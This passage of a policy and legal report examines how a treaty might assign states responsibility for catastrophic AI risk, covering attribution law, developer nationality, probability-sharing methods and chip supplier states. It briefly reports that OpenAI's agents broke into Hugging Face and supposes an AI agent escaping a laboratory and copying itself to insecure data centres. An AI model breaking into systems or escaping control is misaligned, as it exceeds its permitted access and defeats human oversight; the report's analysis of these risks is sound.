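| Ultimate ownership | 80 | 20 |
| Management, if the subsidiary's directors in B decide | 70 | 30 |
| Management, if the parent's executives in A decide | 80 | 20 |
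| Where the researchers work | 74 | 26 |

### Why a score is not a finding of fault

These tests determine which state's total includes a developer, but they do not make the developer's conduct an act of the state. Governments will want to maintain this distinction, because a state that commits a wrongful act owes reparation for it.

The rules on wrongful acts are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the work of a UN body of legal experts. In theory, according to the commentary in a United Nations compilation, a state could answer for everyone linked to it by nationality or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A private firm's conduct is the state's own only in narrow cases, and four articles matter most for AI developers:

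- Article 4 covers state organs. As the International Law Commission worded it, these include any person or entity with that status in the state's own law. An army laboratory that trained a model would qualify.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private railway company with its own police force. Permission is not enough, so a licence to train frontier models would not turn a developer's work into an act of the state.
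- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice has read the control test strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and had helped them select targets. But it did not treat the contras' crimes as American acts, because that would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the particular operations. A criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised group as enough, but the International Court of Justice declined to follow it in 2007.

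By the same reasoning, a developer's accidents would not count as the government's acts just because the government subsidises the developer or gives it defence contracts. State ownership, whether full or partial, is not enough by itself either. But if the government ordered the developer to break into a particular foreign network, the break-in would count as the government's act.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nothing known about the attack suggests that the American government ordered it or adopted it afterwards. The break-in was therefore not an act of the United States under these articles, although a count of incidents would probably include it in the American total.

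A state can breach its own duty of due diligence even when a developer's acts are not attributed to it. This duty requires a government to take the steps that a reasonable government would take to prevent harm, given what it knows and the means it has, but it does not require the government to succeed. The United Nations commentary uses the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. Their act is not the state's, but the state is responsible if it failed to take all necessary steps to protect the building. A government might be in a similar position if it knew a developer was testing hacking agents without proper containment and did nothing.

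It is unclear whether states already owe such a duty for catastrophic AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that they do. They combine the state's duty under human rights law to protect life with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when harm could be irreversible. Their argument relies on precaution being a general principle of international law, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. If courts agreed, every state would owe the duty, so negotiators would still have to divide the work among them.

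A state with a high score is not necessarily in breach. State A could have 80 units and supervise every developer carefully, while State B had 20 units and no AI law. A would have the higher score, but B would be more likely to be at fault.

### Assigning duties by jurisdiction

A treaty can attach duties to jurisdiction, which is a state's legal power over a company, place or person. Nobody would then need to prove fault or show that a developer had caused harm. Under the Commission's articles, states can agree to do or pay something in connection with a lawful activity, and they commit a wrong only if they then fail to do so. The treaty could require each party to license every developer that is registered, managed or doing research on its territory, and to pay a fee for each unit of compute that its developers use.

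The rules for deep-sea mining offer a precedent. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a state sponsor to mine the international seabed. If the company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. The sponsors must make the company follow the rules, but they are not liable for damage from its violations if they have adopted suitable laws and taken suitable steps to enforce them. An AI treaty on this model would require both A and B to license the 10-unit subsidiary, so neither could leave licensing to the other.

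The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further and makes states internationally responsible for what their private companies do in space. The Commission's articles allow special rules like this, but a government whose firms train most of the world's frontier models would have an obvious reason to refuse a similar rule for AI.

Such a government might accept a contribution measure more readily if the treaty specified that scores create no liability. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they similarly recorded that its article on loss and damage from climate change provides no basis for liability or compensation.

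### Google DeepMind, Mistral and Manus

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a California laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis runs it from London, and its parent company has its headquarters in California.

Google DeepMind is American if nationality depends on ultimate ownership. If it depends on where the developer is managed, the answer changes with whether the treaty applies the test to the laboratory, which is based in London, or to its parent, which is based in California. The location of research doesn't identify a single state, because the work takes place in the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries. The place of incorporation doesn't help much either, because the teams that build Google's Gemini models are spread across several companies in the group.

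If Google's London laboratory used around half of Google's compute at the end of 2025, counting it as British would give Britain roughly an eighth of the world's compute, more than twice what Chinese companies owned. Yet Britain could not stop Google from moving the work to California. Scoring by ownership is more sensible here, although Britain could still have a duty to inspect the laboratory.

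The AI developer Mistral has its headquarters in Paris and offices in London and California. Its investors include American venture capital firms and Nvidia. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, agreed to buy about 11 per cent of it. Mistral is French by incorporation and management, and also under a control test unless a foreign shareholder gains control. Dividing its score by shareholding would assign part of the score to the United States and the Netherlands, even if their investors had no say in its research.

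Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users, is harder to assign to a state because its position changed three times in little more than a year. It has relied on other companies' models, so it would add little to a count of training compute, but its history is a useful test of the rules.

Butterfly Effect, the parent company of the AI agent Manus, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That December, Meta announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency announced a decision prohibiting the purchase and ordering the parties to undo it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent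 operations*.

Manus was Singaporean by headquarters when Meta bought it and American by ownership afterwards. China's government still opened a probe into whether the sale broke laws on export controls and technology transfer, according to Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. It also had some power over the people involved. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* mentions reports that Beijing restricted foreign travel by two of the co-founders, who later appeared at a product launch in Singapore.

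Manus became independent again on 1 September 2026, but which state it belongs to is no clearer. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). A month later, Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* that Tencent, a Chinese technology group, might take the biggest stake. In October Tencent joined a funding round of more than $500 million led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

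Manus did not disclose its new shareholding structure when it resumed independent operations, according to 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司*. The article also reports that the founder has set up a new company in Beijing. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that Manus is hiring a team to make products for the Chinese market.

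| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Singapore |
| Ultimate owner | Founders and investors | Meta (United States) | Unclear |
| Staff | Mainly in China | Mainly outside China | New team forming in China |

A state that claims the power to cancel a developer's sale can hardly deny that it has influence over the developer, so other parties could ask China to accept some duties for Manus. But being able to block a sale doesn't let a state supervise the developer's daily work, and while Meta owned Manus, Singapore and the United States were probably better placed to test its agents.

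When a developer's ownership is unclear, a treaty could assign its whole score to the state where it has its registered office until the developer shows who controls it. That state would then have a reason to demand the ownership records.

### Researchers and what they know

None of the four tests accounts for where researchers learned their skills. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in the Soviet Union, grew up partly in Israel, studied in Canada and built his career in the United States. In 2024 he co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence, with offices in California and Tel Aviv. Several countries could claim a part in his work, or deny having one if a treaty assigned duties on that basis.

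Many AI researchers have moved between countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied leading researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. About 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent were working in the United States and 28 per cent in China.

According to a chart from The Economist, reproduced by the bank MUFG, about 2,150 first authors of papers at the 2025 conference worked in China, 1,810 in the United States and 230 in Britain. The figures cover all first authors, not just the leading ones, so they do not prove that China has overtaken the United States in top talent. Frontier laboratories also keep much of their most valuable work secret, so conference papers are a weak guide to who builds the most capable models.

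One argument for counting education is that State A's firms might have reached each level of capability later if State B's universities had trained fewer researchers. Suppose 40 per cent of the researchers at A's firms studied in B, and a treaty gives half the responsibility for their work to the state that educated them. A fifth of A's 70 units, or 14 units, would then move to B, changing the scores from 70 and 30 to 56 and 44.

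B would have good reason to object, because it paid for the researchers' education, lost them to A, and would now owe more under the treaty. Its universities taught them mathematics and programming, which other graduates use to design medicines or make AI safer. Some of the researchers would have studied abroad if B had not offered them a place. A charge on education would also give governments a reason to train fewer scientists.

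Knowledge is also difficult to count, because people can share it without giving it up. Shipping 1,000 chips from state A to state B leaves A with 1,000 fewer, but when a researcher moves from A to B, her former colleagues still know most of what she knows, so subtracting her knowledge from A's total would be wrong. Knowledge also has no unit of measurement. One person may know a trick that halves the cost of training, while a hundred others know only what is in the textbooks.

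China could order the parties to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, for example, and Manus could delete users' data from the months under Meta. But Meta's engineers would still know whatever they had learned from Manus's team.

Supporters of a simpler rule can reply that jurisdiction over current work is enough. The state that licenses a laboratory can set rules for everyone who works there, wherever they studied, whereas a university's home state has no control over what its graduates do at a foreign company 20 years later. Knowledge that matters also tends to show up in what a developer can build. If a researcher takes a valuable method from A to B, B's models will improve, and an indicator based on capability will count the improvement for B without anyone tracing where the idea came from. (An indicator based on compute would miss it.)

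This reply is convincing for licensing and inspection. It is less complete as an account of contribution, because a state can help cause a risk it cannot control. But the link between a university degree and a catastrophe is so remote and hard to measure that leaving education out probably loses little.

Researchers who work for a developer outside the treaty are a harder case, because their laboratory may be outside every party's jurisdiction. A state can still regulate its own nationals abroad. In October 2022, for example, the United States began requiring American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Parties to an AI treaty could apply a similar rule to their own nationals who join an unlicensed frontier laboratory.

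## Whether national contributions to catastrophe risk add up

Once a treaty assigns each developer to a state, the parties can add up AI activity, but the risk it creates is harder to add up. If one country emits 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide and another emits 60, the atmosphere receives 110 tonnes. But if one country's AI activity has a 50 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and another's has a 60 per cent chance, the combined chance cannot be 110 per cent.

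### Combining two probabilities

In the four-state example, only States A and B have AI developers. Let pA be A's standalone probability, the chance that A's activity would cause a catastrophe within an agreed period if no other state were active, and let pB be the same for B. Suppose for now that the two risks are independent, meaning that A's activity is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whether or not B's would cause one.

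A avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − pA, and B does with probability 1 − pB. The world gets through the period only if both do, so the global probability is:

P = 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB) = pA + pB − pA × pB

The last term is the overlap, the chance that each state's activity would have been enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. A simple sum counts those cases twice.

If A's probability is 5 per cent and B's is 4 per cent, the global risk is 8.8 per cent, and the simple sum of 9 is close enough for any treaty. If the probabilities are 50 and 40 per cent, the global risk is 70 per cent and the sum is 90. (A's firms use 70 units of compute and B's use 30, so these figures assume that B's developers are more dangerous per unit.)

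The overlap between national risks is small when the global risk is low. If two equally dangerous states produce a global risk of 10 per cent, the overlap is only about a quarter of a percentage point. Governments can therefore add up national figures if they put the global risk at a few per cent, but not if they think it is very high.

### Dividing the overlap

In the high-risk case, negotiators have 70 points to divide, and the dispute is over the 20 points of overlap.

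A state's leave-one-out contribution is the fall in global risk if its activity stopped and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the risk is 70 per cent with states A and B both active, 50 per cent with only A, and 40 per cent with only B. A then contributes 30 points and B contributes 20. These add up to only 50 because neither contribution includes the 20 points of risk from cases where each state would cause the catastrophe on its own, so removing just one would not prevent it.

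As in the climate example, the Shapley value averages the risk each state adds over every order in which the states could join. If A joins first, it adds 50 points and B then adds 20. If B joins first, it adds 40 and A then adds 30. The averages are 40 for A and 30 for B, which add up to the global figure of 70. The shares always add up to the global figure, because the increases in each order start from zero and sum to it. With two states whose risks are independent, each state is assigned half of the overlap.

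*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of individual agents. It lists other properties of Shapley values that negotiators would probably want. Two contributors that make the same difference in every combination get the same amount, and one that never makes a difference gets nothing.

The drawback of Shapley values is that an analyst needs a risk figure for every combination of states, which means 16 figures for four states and 1,024 for ten. Only one of those combinations exists. The result also depends on how the treaty groups countries. Suppose B splits into two equal states whose joint risk is still 40 per cent. The two new states' Shapley values add up to 30.4 instead of 30, and A's falls to 39.6. The difference is small, but members of the European Union might argue about whether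 to count as one party.

Hazards avoid this problem. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, which is related to the probability by P = 1 − e^(−H). The chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the cumulative hazards of independent states add exactly:

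- for A, −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693
- for B, −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.511
- for both, −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.204

A has 57.6 per cent of the total hazard, so dividing the 70 points in proportion gives A about 40.3 and B about 29.7. Splitting B in two would not change A's share. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also works on a logarithmic scale and uses Shapley values to divide the increase in cyber risk among four risk factors.

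| Method | State A | State B | Total | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone probability | 50 | 40 | 90 | 56% |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 70 | 57% |
| Share of cumulative hazard | 40.3 | 29.7 | 70 | 58% |

The choice of method changes the total a lot but barely changes A's share. On a bill of $1 billion, it would change A's payment by at most $44 million, or about 8 per cent. The choice between two sets of chip data changed China's payment by about half. If the states really are independent, negotiators should probably spend their time on the indicator rather than the method. The method matters more if the treaty charges a fixed fee per point of risk, because it would then collect fees on 50 to 90 points for the same global risk, depending on the method.

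### When marginal shares sum to one

Another way to measure a state's contribution is to take the rate at which global risk would rise with a little more of its activity, and multiply that rate by the amount of activity. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give a theorem on when contributions calculated this way add up to the total. Their paper is about the risk-rated datasets, hardware and models of a single AI system, but the mathematics applies equally to states.

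The theorem assumes that total risk is a smooth function of the ratings, with no jumps or kinks, and that doubling every rating doubles the total. The total then equals the sum of each rating multiplied by its marginal effect, so the shares sum to one. If raising a rating also never lowers the total, no share is negative.

Probabilities of a shared catastrophe fail the doubling test. Doubling A's 50 per cent and B's 40 per cent gives 100 and 80, but the global risk cannot double from 70 to 140 per cent. Calculating the amounts anyway gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30 points, for A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 20 points, for B. These are the leave-one-out contributions again, and they sum to 50 points, 20 short of the global risk. Non-linear warming causes the same problem, which is why Trudinger and Enting had several methods to compare. Cumulative hazards pass the test if the states' risks are independent,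 because the total is then their sum.

Banerjee and Raju describe the doubling assumption as a modelling choice that may suit risk models built to be nearly additive, not as a general property of AI risk. Negotiators would therefore have to assume that the theorem's conditions hold in the world before they could treat marginal shares as complete.

### A leader, a follower and a race

So far the probabilities have been inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives them from a model of two countries that develop AI at the same time. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leading country 18 months at full speed.

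The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, or diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

Each country's hazard at any moment depends on how capable its models are, how fast they are improving and how much it knows about safety:

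λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and h(F) is the danger of having models of that capability in use. k(F) × speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the leader's normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64 per cent, but the follower learns half as fast.

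Gan divides the global risk between the countries by cause-specific incidence, the probability that the first catastrophe comes from a particular country. For country j, this is:

I_j = ∫ λ_j(t) × e^(−Λ_A(t) − Λ_B(t)) dt

Λ is a country's cumulative hazard up to time t, so the exponential is the chance that neither country has caused a catastrophe by then. Multiplying it by country j's hazard gives the chance that j causes the first one at that moment, and the integral sums these chances over time. Only one country can be first, so the two incidences add up exactly to the global probability.

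When both countries race at full speed, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent, of which 67 points come from the leader and 13 from the follower. With no follower, the leader's probability would be 75 per cent. Removing the follower would therefore lower the global risk by only about 5 points, although 13 points come from it. The other 8 points are cases in which the follower causes a catastrophe first but the leader would have caused one later. The same subtraction does not work for the leader, because the follower would develop more slowly without a leader to learn from.

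Incidence depends on timing. In the example with 50 and 40 per cent, if all of A's danger comes before B's, A's incidence is 50 points and B's is 20. If B's danger comes first, B's incidence is 40 and A's is 30. The Shapley values are the averages of these two cases. A state can therefore lower its incidence by being dangerous later than its rival, but that is not a good reason to ask less of it.

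#### Why a limit on one country can raise the global risk

One policy in the model is a risk ceiling on the leader alone. The leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly hazard below a maximum and moves the compute it saves into safety research. This lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if there is no follower, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 per cent if the follower is racing.

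This is because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end. Hazard rises steeply with capability. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in that period. Slowing down there lets the follower draw close. If the leader stopped, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up at any point in the full-speed race, but as little as 1.5 months under the ceiling. Two countries then have extremely capable models, one with much less safety knowledge, and it takes longer for either to finish. By the independence formula, the follower's own chance of causing a catastrophe before the race ends rises from about 20 per cent to about 90 per cent.

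| | Full-speed race | Leader under a risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's probability with no follower | 75% | 65% |
| Global probability | 80% | 97% |
| First catastrophe from the leader | 67 points | 49 points |
| First catastrophe from the follower | 13 points | 47 points |

(The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

This result should worry anyone who wants to base duties on incidence. The leader's share of the global risk falls from 84 per cent to about 51, so it would bear a smaller part of the duties after adopting a policy that made the world more dangerous. The follower's score would more than triple even though it had not changed its own policy.

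Other kinds of restraint work better in the model. If the leader uses 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety research throughout, instead of 50 and 5 per cent, the global probability of catastrophe falls to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 per cent. A much longer pause would let the follower overtake.

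As Gan says, all of these figures come from a calibrated scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the six-month lag are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other inputs are assumptions. The rise from 80 to 97 per cent also depends on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, for example because the winner then stops the other. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the global probability is 99 per cent with or without the ceiling. The model shows that restraint by one country can backfire, but it is weak evidence about how often that would happen.

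### When one state's conduct changes another's risk

The leader's pace affects the follower's danger in this model, so the two countries are no longer separate sources of risk with fixed probabilities. Real countries probably also affect each other's risk, and not only through pace.

Racing may make every developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information about each other's capabilities can too, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to skimp on safety. Publishing national scores for contribution to risk would provide some of this information, so it could add to the danger.

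Suppose that A and B would each take care and run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if alone, but that each runs a 30 per cent risk in a race. The global risk is then 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, although the standalone risks add up to only 20 per cent. Each state's leave-one-out contribution is 41 percentage points, because its exit would end the race and reduce the risk to 10 per cent. These contributions add up to 82 points, so racing makes the leave-one-out total too high, whereas it was too low with fixed, independent risks. The Shapley values are 25.5 points each and still add up to 51, but they would be the same whichever state had started the race.

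A catastrophe may also require both states, which is the reverse of overlap. For example, an AI agent might escape from a laboratory in A but survive only if it can copy itself to badly secured data centres in B. Neither state would pose this risk alone, but either could prevent the catastrophe. A chip supplier that both states depend on would be in the same position.

A leader that protects its methods badly adds to the global risk when a follower copies them, but cause-specific incidence assigns the resulting danger to the follower. Gan tested a case in which the follower learns from the leader at half the original rate while the leader pauses for 12 months. The global probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 25 per cent, and to 18 per cent if the leader uses its longer lead to extend the pause to 15 months.

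Safety research can make a state's contribution negative. Suppose A's own activity carries a 5 per cent risk, but A publishes safety research that lowers B's risk from 40 to 30 per cent. The global risk with both states active is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or 33.5 per cent. Without A it would be 40 per cent. A's leave-one-out contribution is therefore −6.5 points, and its Shapley value, the average of 5 and −6.5, is −0.75. Incidence can never be negative, so it would give A a positive score even though A lowers the global risk.

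Shared safety research helps more when someone slows down to use it. In Gan's scenario where each country's danger continues until it finishes, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves global risk at 94 per cent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 per cent. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### When either state alone would be enough

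Now suppose that developers in A and B all rely on the same safety method, which has a 40 per cent chance of failing on very capable models. If it fails, either state's models would cause a catastrophe on their own. The global risk is therefore 40 per cent whether one or both states are active. Each state's leave-one-out contribution is zero, so each government could truthfully say that stopping alone would not reduce the risk.

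Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined. In the standard example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether the man died, but few people would call them blameless.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that we should not judge an act only by the difference it makes by itself, because it can also be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, the relevant group is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example, that group is A and B together, so a contribution of zero does not excuse either of them.

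Four years later, Parfit (1988) changed his mind. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough after all. He now argued that blame depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted. A shooter who does not know about the other expects to kill and is to blame for that, whatever the other does. If the two agreed in advance to shoot, each is to blame for making the other's shot more likely.

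Even under this later argument, a state has little excuse, because governments rarely know what their rivals will do. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will stop, A's expected contribution is 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. It falls to zero only if A is certain that B will carry on. A government that encourages the race, much like the shooters who agreed in advance, also makes its rival less likely to stop.

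If A were certain that B would continue, and A would lose something by stopping, then stopping alone would harm A without reducing the risk. Parfit treats this as a coordination problem, in which both states could do better but neither can do so alone. One solution is a treaty in which A promises to stop on condition that B does. The agreement as a whole would remove all 40 points of risk.

Philosophers disagree about whether sets of acts matter morally. Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, should look only at single acts, and Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's original position against him. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) takes a middle position by separating causal responsibility from marginal contribution. An act can be among the causes of a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. But it belongs to the harmful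 set only if it has its own tendency to cause the harm, and being part of a group is not enough.

That distinction would help decide which states a treaty should count. States A and B both run models that could cause the catastrophe, so it should count both. It should not count State C for its video-recommendation chips, even though they are part of the same industry.

A leave-one-out contribution of zero is therefore a poor reason to exempt a state from duties. The Shapley value gives each state 20 points here, which seems fair for dividing costs, but it does not predict what would happen if one state withdrew. In a 1984 chapter, Parfit also rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each participant with a fixed part of the joint result. Negotiators could divide costs by Shapley value, but they should set limits on AI development according to how much risk a joint limit would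 remove.

### Which risks nearly add up

An example from Parfit shows the difference between effects that add up and effects that do not. Many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Each pint does the same good, however many others contribute, until the cart is full and any extra water overflows.

For smaller harms that can happen many times, the expected number of incidents from each state can be added together. If state A's AI systems cause an average of 12 serious break-ins a year and state B's cause 8, the expected total is 20, even if the two numbers are not independent. Racing and copied methods can still change both numbers, so removing one state might lower the total by more or less than its own count. The damage may not add up in the same way, because a second attack on a power grid could do more harm than the first if the repair crews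 are already busy.

An irreversible loss of control over AI can happen only once, so all the problems of overlap apply. A pandemic caused with the help of AI is an intermediate case, because it could happen more than once, but governments would probably restrict AI so much after the first that the chance of a second would be quite different.

Scoring states over short periods brings the sum of their scores closer to the global risk, even for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose A's 50 per cent and B's 40 per cent are spread evenly over ten years. In the first year, A's probability is 6.7 per cent and B's is 5.0 per cent. They add up to 11.7 per cent, close to the global risk of 11.3 per cent. With yearly scores, the overlap would be so small that negotiators would not need to agree on a method for dividing it.

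Scoring risk over short periods keeps the overlap between states' contributions small only if the danger builds up gradually and comes from separate sources. In Gan's full-speed scenario, most of the leader's hazard falls within three months, so a yearly score would still contain a large overlap. If both states' models shared a flaw, the overlap would be complete however short the period.

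## The responsibility of states that supply chips and chipmaking tools

In the four-state example, State D makes every chip but scores zero because it trains no models. D is an enabler state, meaning it supplies an input to frontier AI without developing frontier models. No real country has quite as much power over the industry as D, because several countries each control a different step in making a chip.

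### What each state could withhold

American companies design most frontier AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, Stanford HAI reports, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Designers rely on specialised software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. In 2025 the US government required licences to sell this software to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later.

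The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures virtually every leading AI chip. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It also needs light-sensitive chemicals called photoresists, which come mostly from Japan. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC uses a packaging method called CoWoS to join the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough.

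The shares for Japan and South Korea below are rough figures for 2025.

| Supplier | Main contribution | Share | Short-term substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines (ASML) | 100% | None for the most advanced chips |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging (TSMC) | Nearly all leading AI chips | Very little |
| Japan | Photoresists, and machines that apply them | About 90% of photoresists | Very little |
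| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 80% | Micron (United States), in part |
| United States | Chip design (Nvidia and others), design software | Over 60% of compute from Nvidia alone | Huawei's chips, in small numbers |

These measures would take effect at different speeds. If TSMC stopped shipping, the supply of new leading chips would fall almost to zero within months. If the Netherlands blocked sales of new EUV machines, the effect would take longer, since TSMC could keep using its existing machines for as long as ASML maintained them. In either case, chips already in data centres would keep running. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so if all supply stopped today, in a year the world would still have about 30 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

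China's chipmakers have no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from ASML, so they expose each wafer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, many of which ASML sold them. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80. The process is slow and expensive, but China's largest chipmaker uses it to produce Huawei's AI processors.

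### An indispensable supplier in the Shapley calculation

In the high-risk case, the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent with only A's developers active, 40 per cent with only B's and 70 per cent with both. Suppose that the risk is zero without D's chips. A, B and D can join in six orders, and each state's Shapley value is the average of the risk it adds across those orders, shown in the last row.

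| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| B, A, D | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A, D, B | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| B, D, A | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| D, A, B | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| D, B, A | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **18.3** | **13.3** | **38.3** |

D receives 55 per cent of the responsibility, more than the two developer states combined. It would pay $548 million of a $1 billion bill, while A would pay $262 million and B $190 million.

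Someone could argue that this is a real finding. D's withdrawal would remove all 70 points of risk, whereas A's would remove 30 and B's 20, so a measure that gave D nothing would leave out the state where action would reduce risk most.

A supplier state's measured responsibility depends heavily on how many suppliers are counted. If several states each supply an indispensable input for the chips, each can claim a share of the responsibility.

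| Indispensable suppliers | Points for each supplier | Points for A | Points for B | Suppliers' combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 55% |
| 2 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 71% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 87% |
| 25 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 97% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. A single chip directly involves 25 countries on average, according to an industry briefing that Evertiq (2025) describes. Most are presumably replaceable, but negotiators would have no obvious place to end the list of those that are not. ASML's EUV machines, for example, need mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The more carefully negotiators traced the supply chain, the less responsibility would remain for the states whose firms build the dangerous models.

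Substitutes also change the result. If B could make inferior chips at home that were enough to create a 10 per cent risk without D, D's value would fall to 33.3 and B's would rise to 18.3. D could cause this by selling B chipmaking machines, which would lower D's own score without making the world any safer.

A supplier may also depend on a developer state. If D cannot make chips without A's design software, A and D get 31.7 points each and B gets 6.7. The United States is in A's position, so counting it only as a developer would understate its share.

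The formula also does not account for knowledge, intent or benefit. D would get the same 38.3 points if it did not know what its customers were building, if it had designed the chips for a weapons programme, or if it had given them away.

The Shapley value does measure leverage. In 1954 the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used it to measure voting power in committees. By this measure, the five states with a veto held 98.7 per cent of the power in the UN Security Council, which then had 11 members. That figure reasonably describes who could block a decision, but it would be strange to blame the five for 98.7 per cent of every bad resolution. D's 55 per cent is likewise better read as evidence of its capability to act.

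### Aid or assistance under international law

Under article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. Under the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act, and its help must contribute significantly. Even then, the helper is responsible only for its own part in the harm.

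Ordinary chip sales do not meet this standard today. Training a frontier model breaks no general rule of international law, so there is usually no wrongful act to assist. The buyer is normally a private company, whose conduct is not an act of its state. The seller is normally private too, although a government's decision to grant an export licence is an act of the state. A general awareness that somebody might misuse the chips is not the same as knowledge of a particular wrongful act.

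Article 16 could apply if D's government approved a shipment to A's army, knowing and intending that the army would use the chips to attack C's power grid. A treaty could make Article 16 cover more sales. If A and D both joined a treaty that banned untested frontier models, D could also be responsible if its government knowingly licensed chips to help a state laboratory in A build one. If D had not joined, the second condition would fail because building the model would not have been wrongful for D, which gives supplier states a reason not to sign.

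### Arms exporters and fossil-fuel producers

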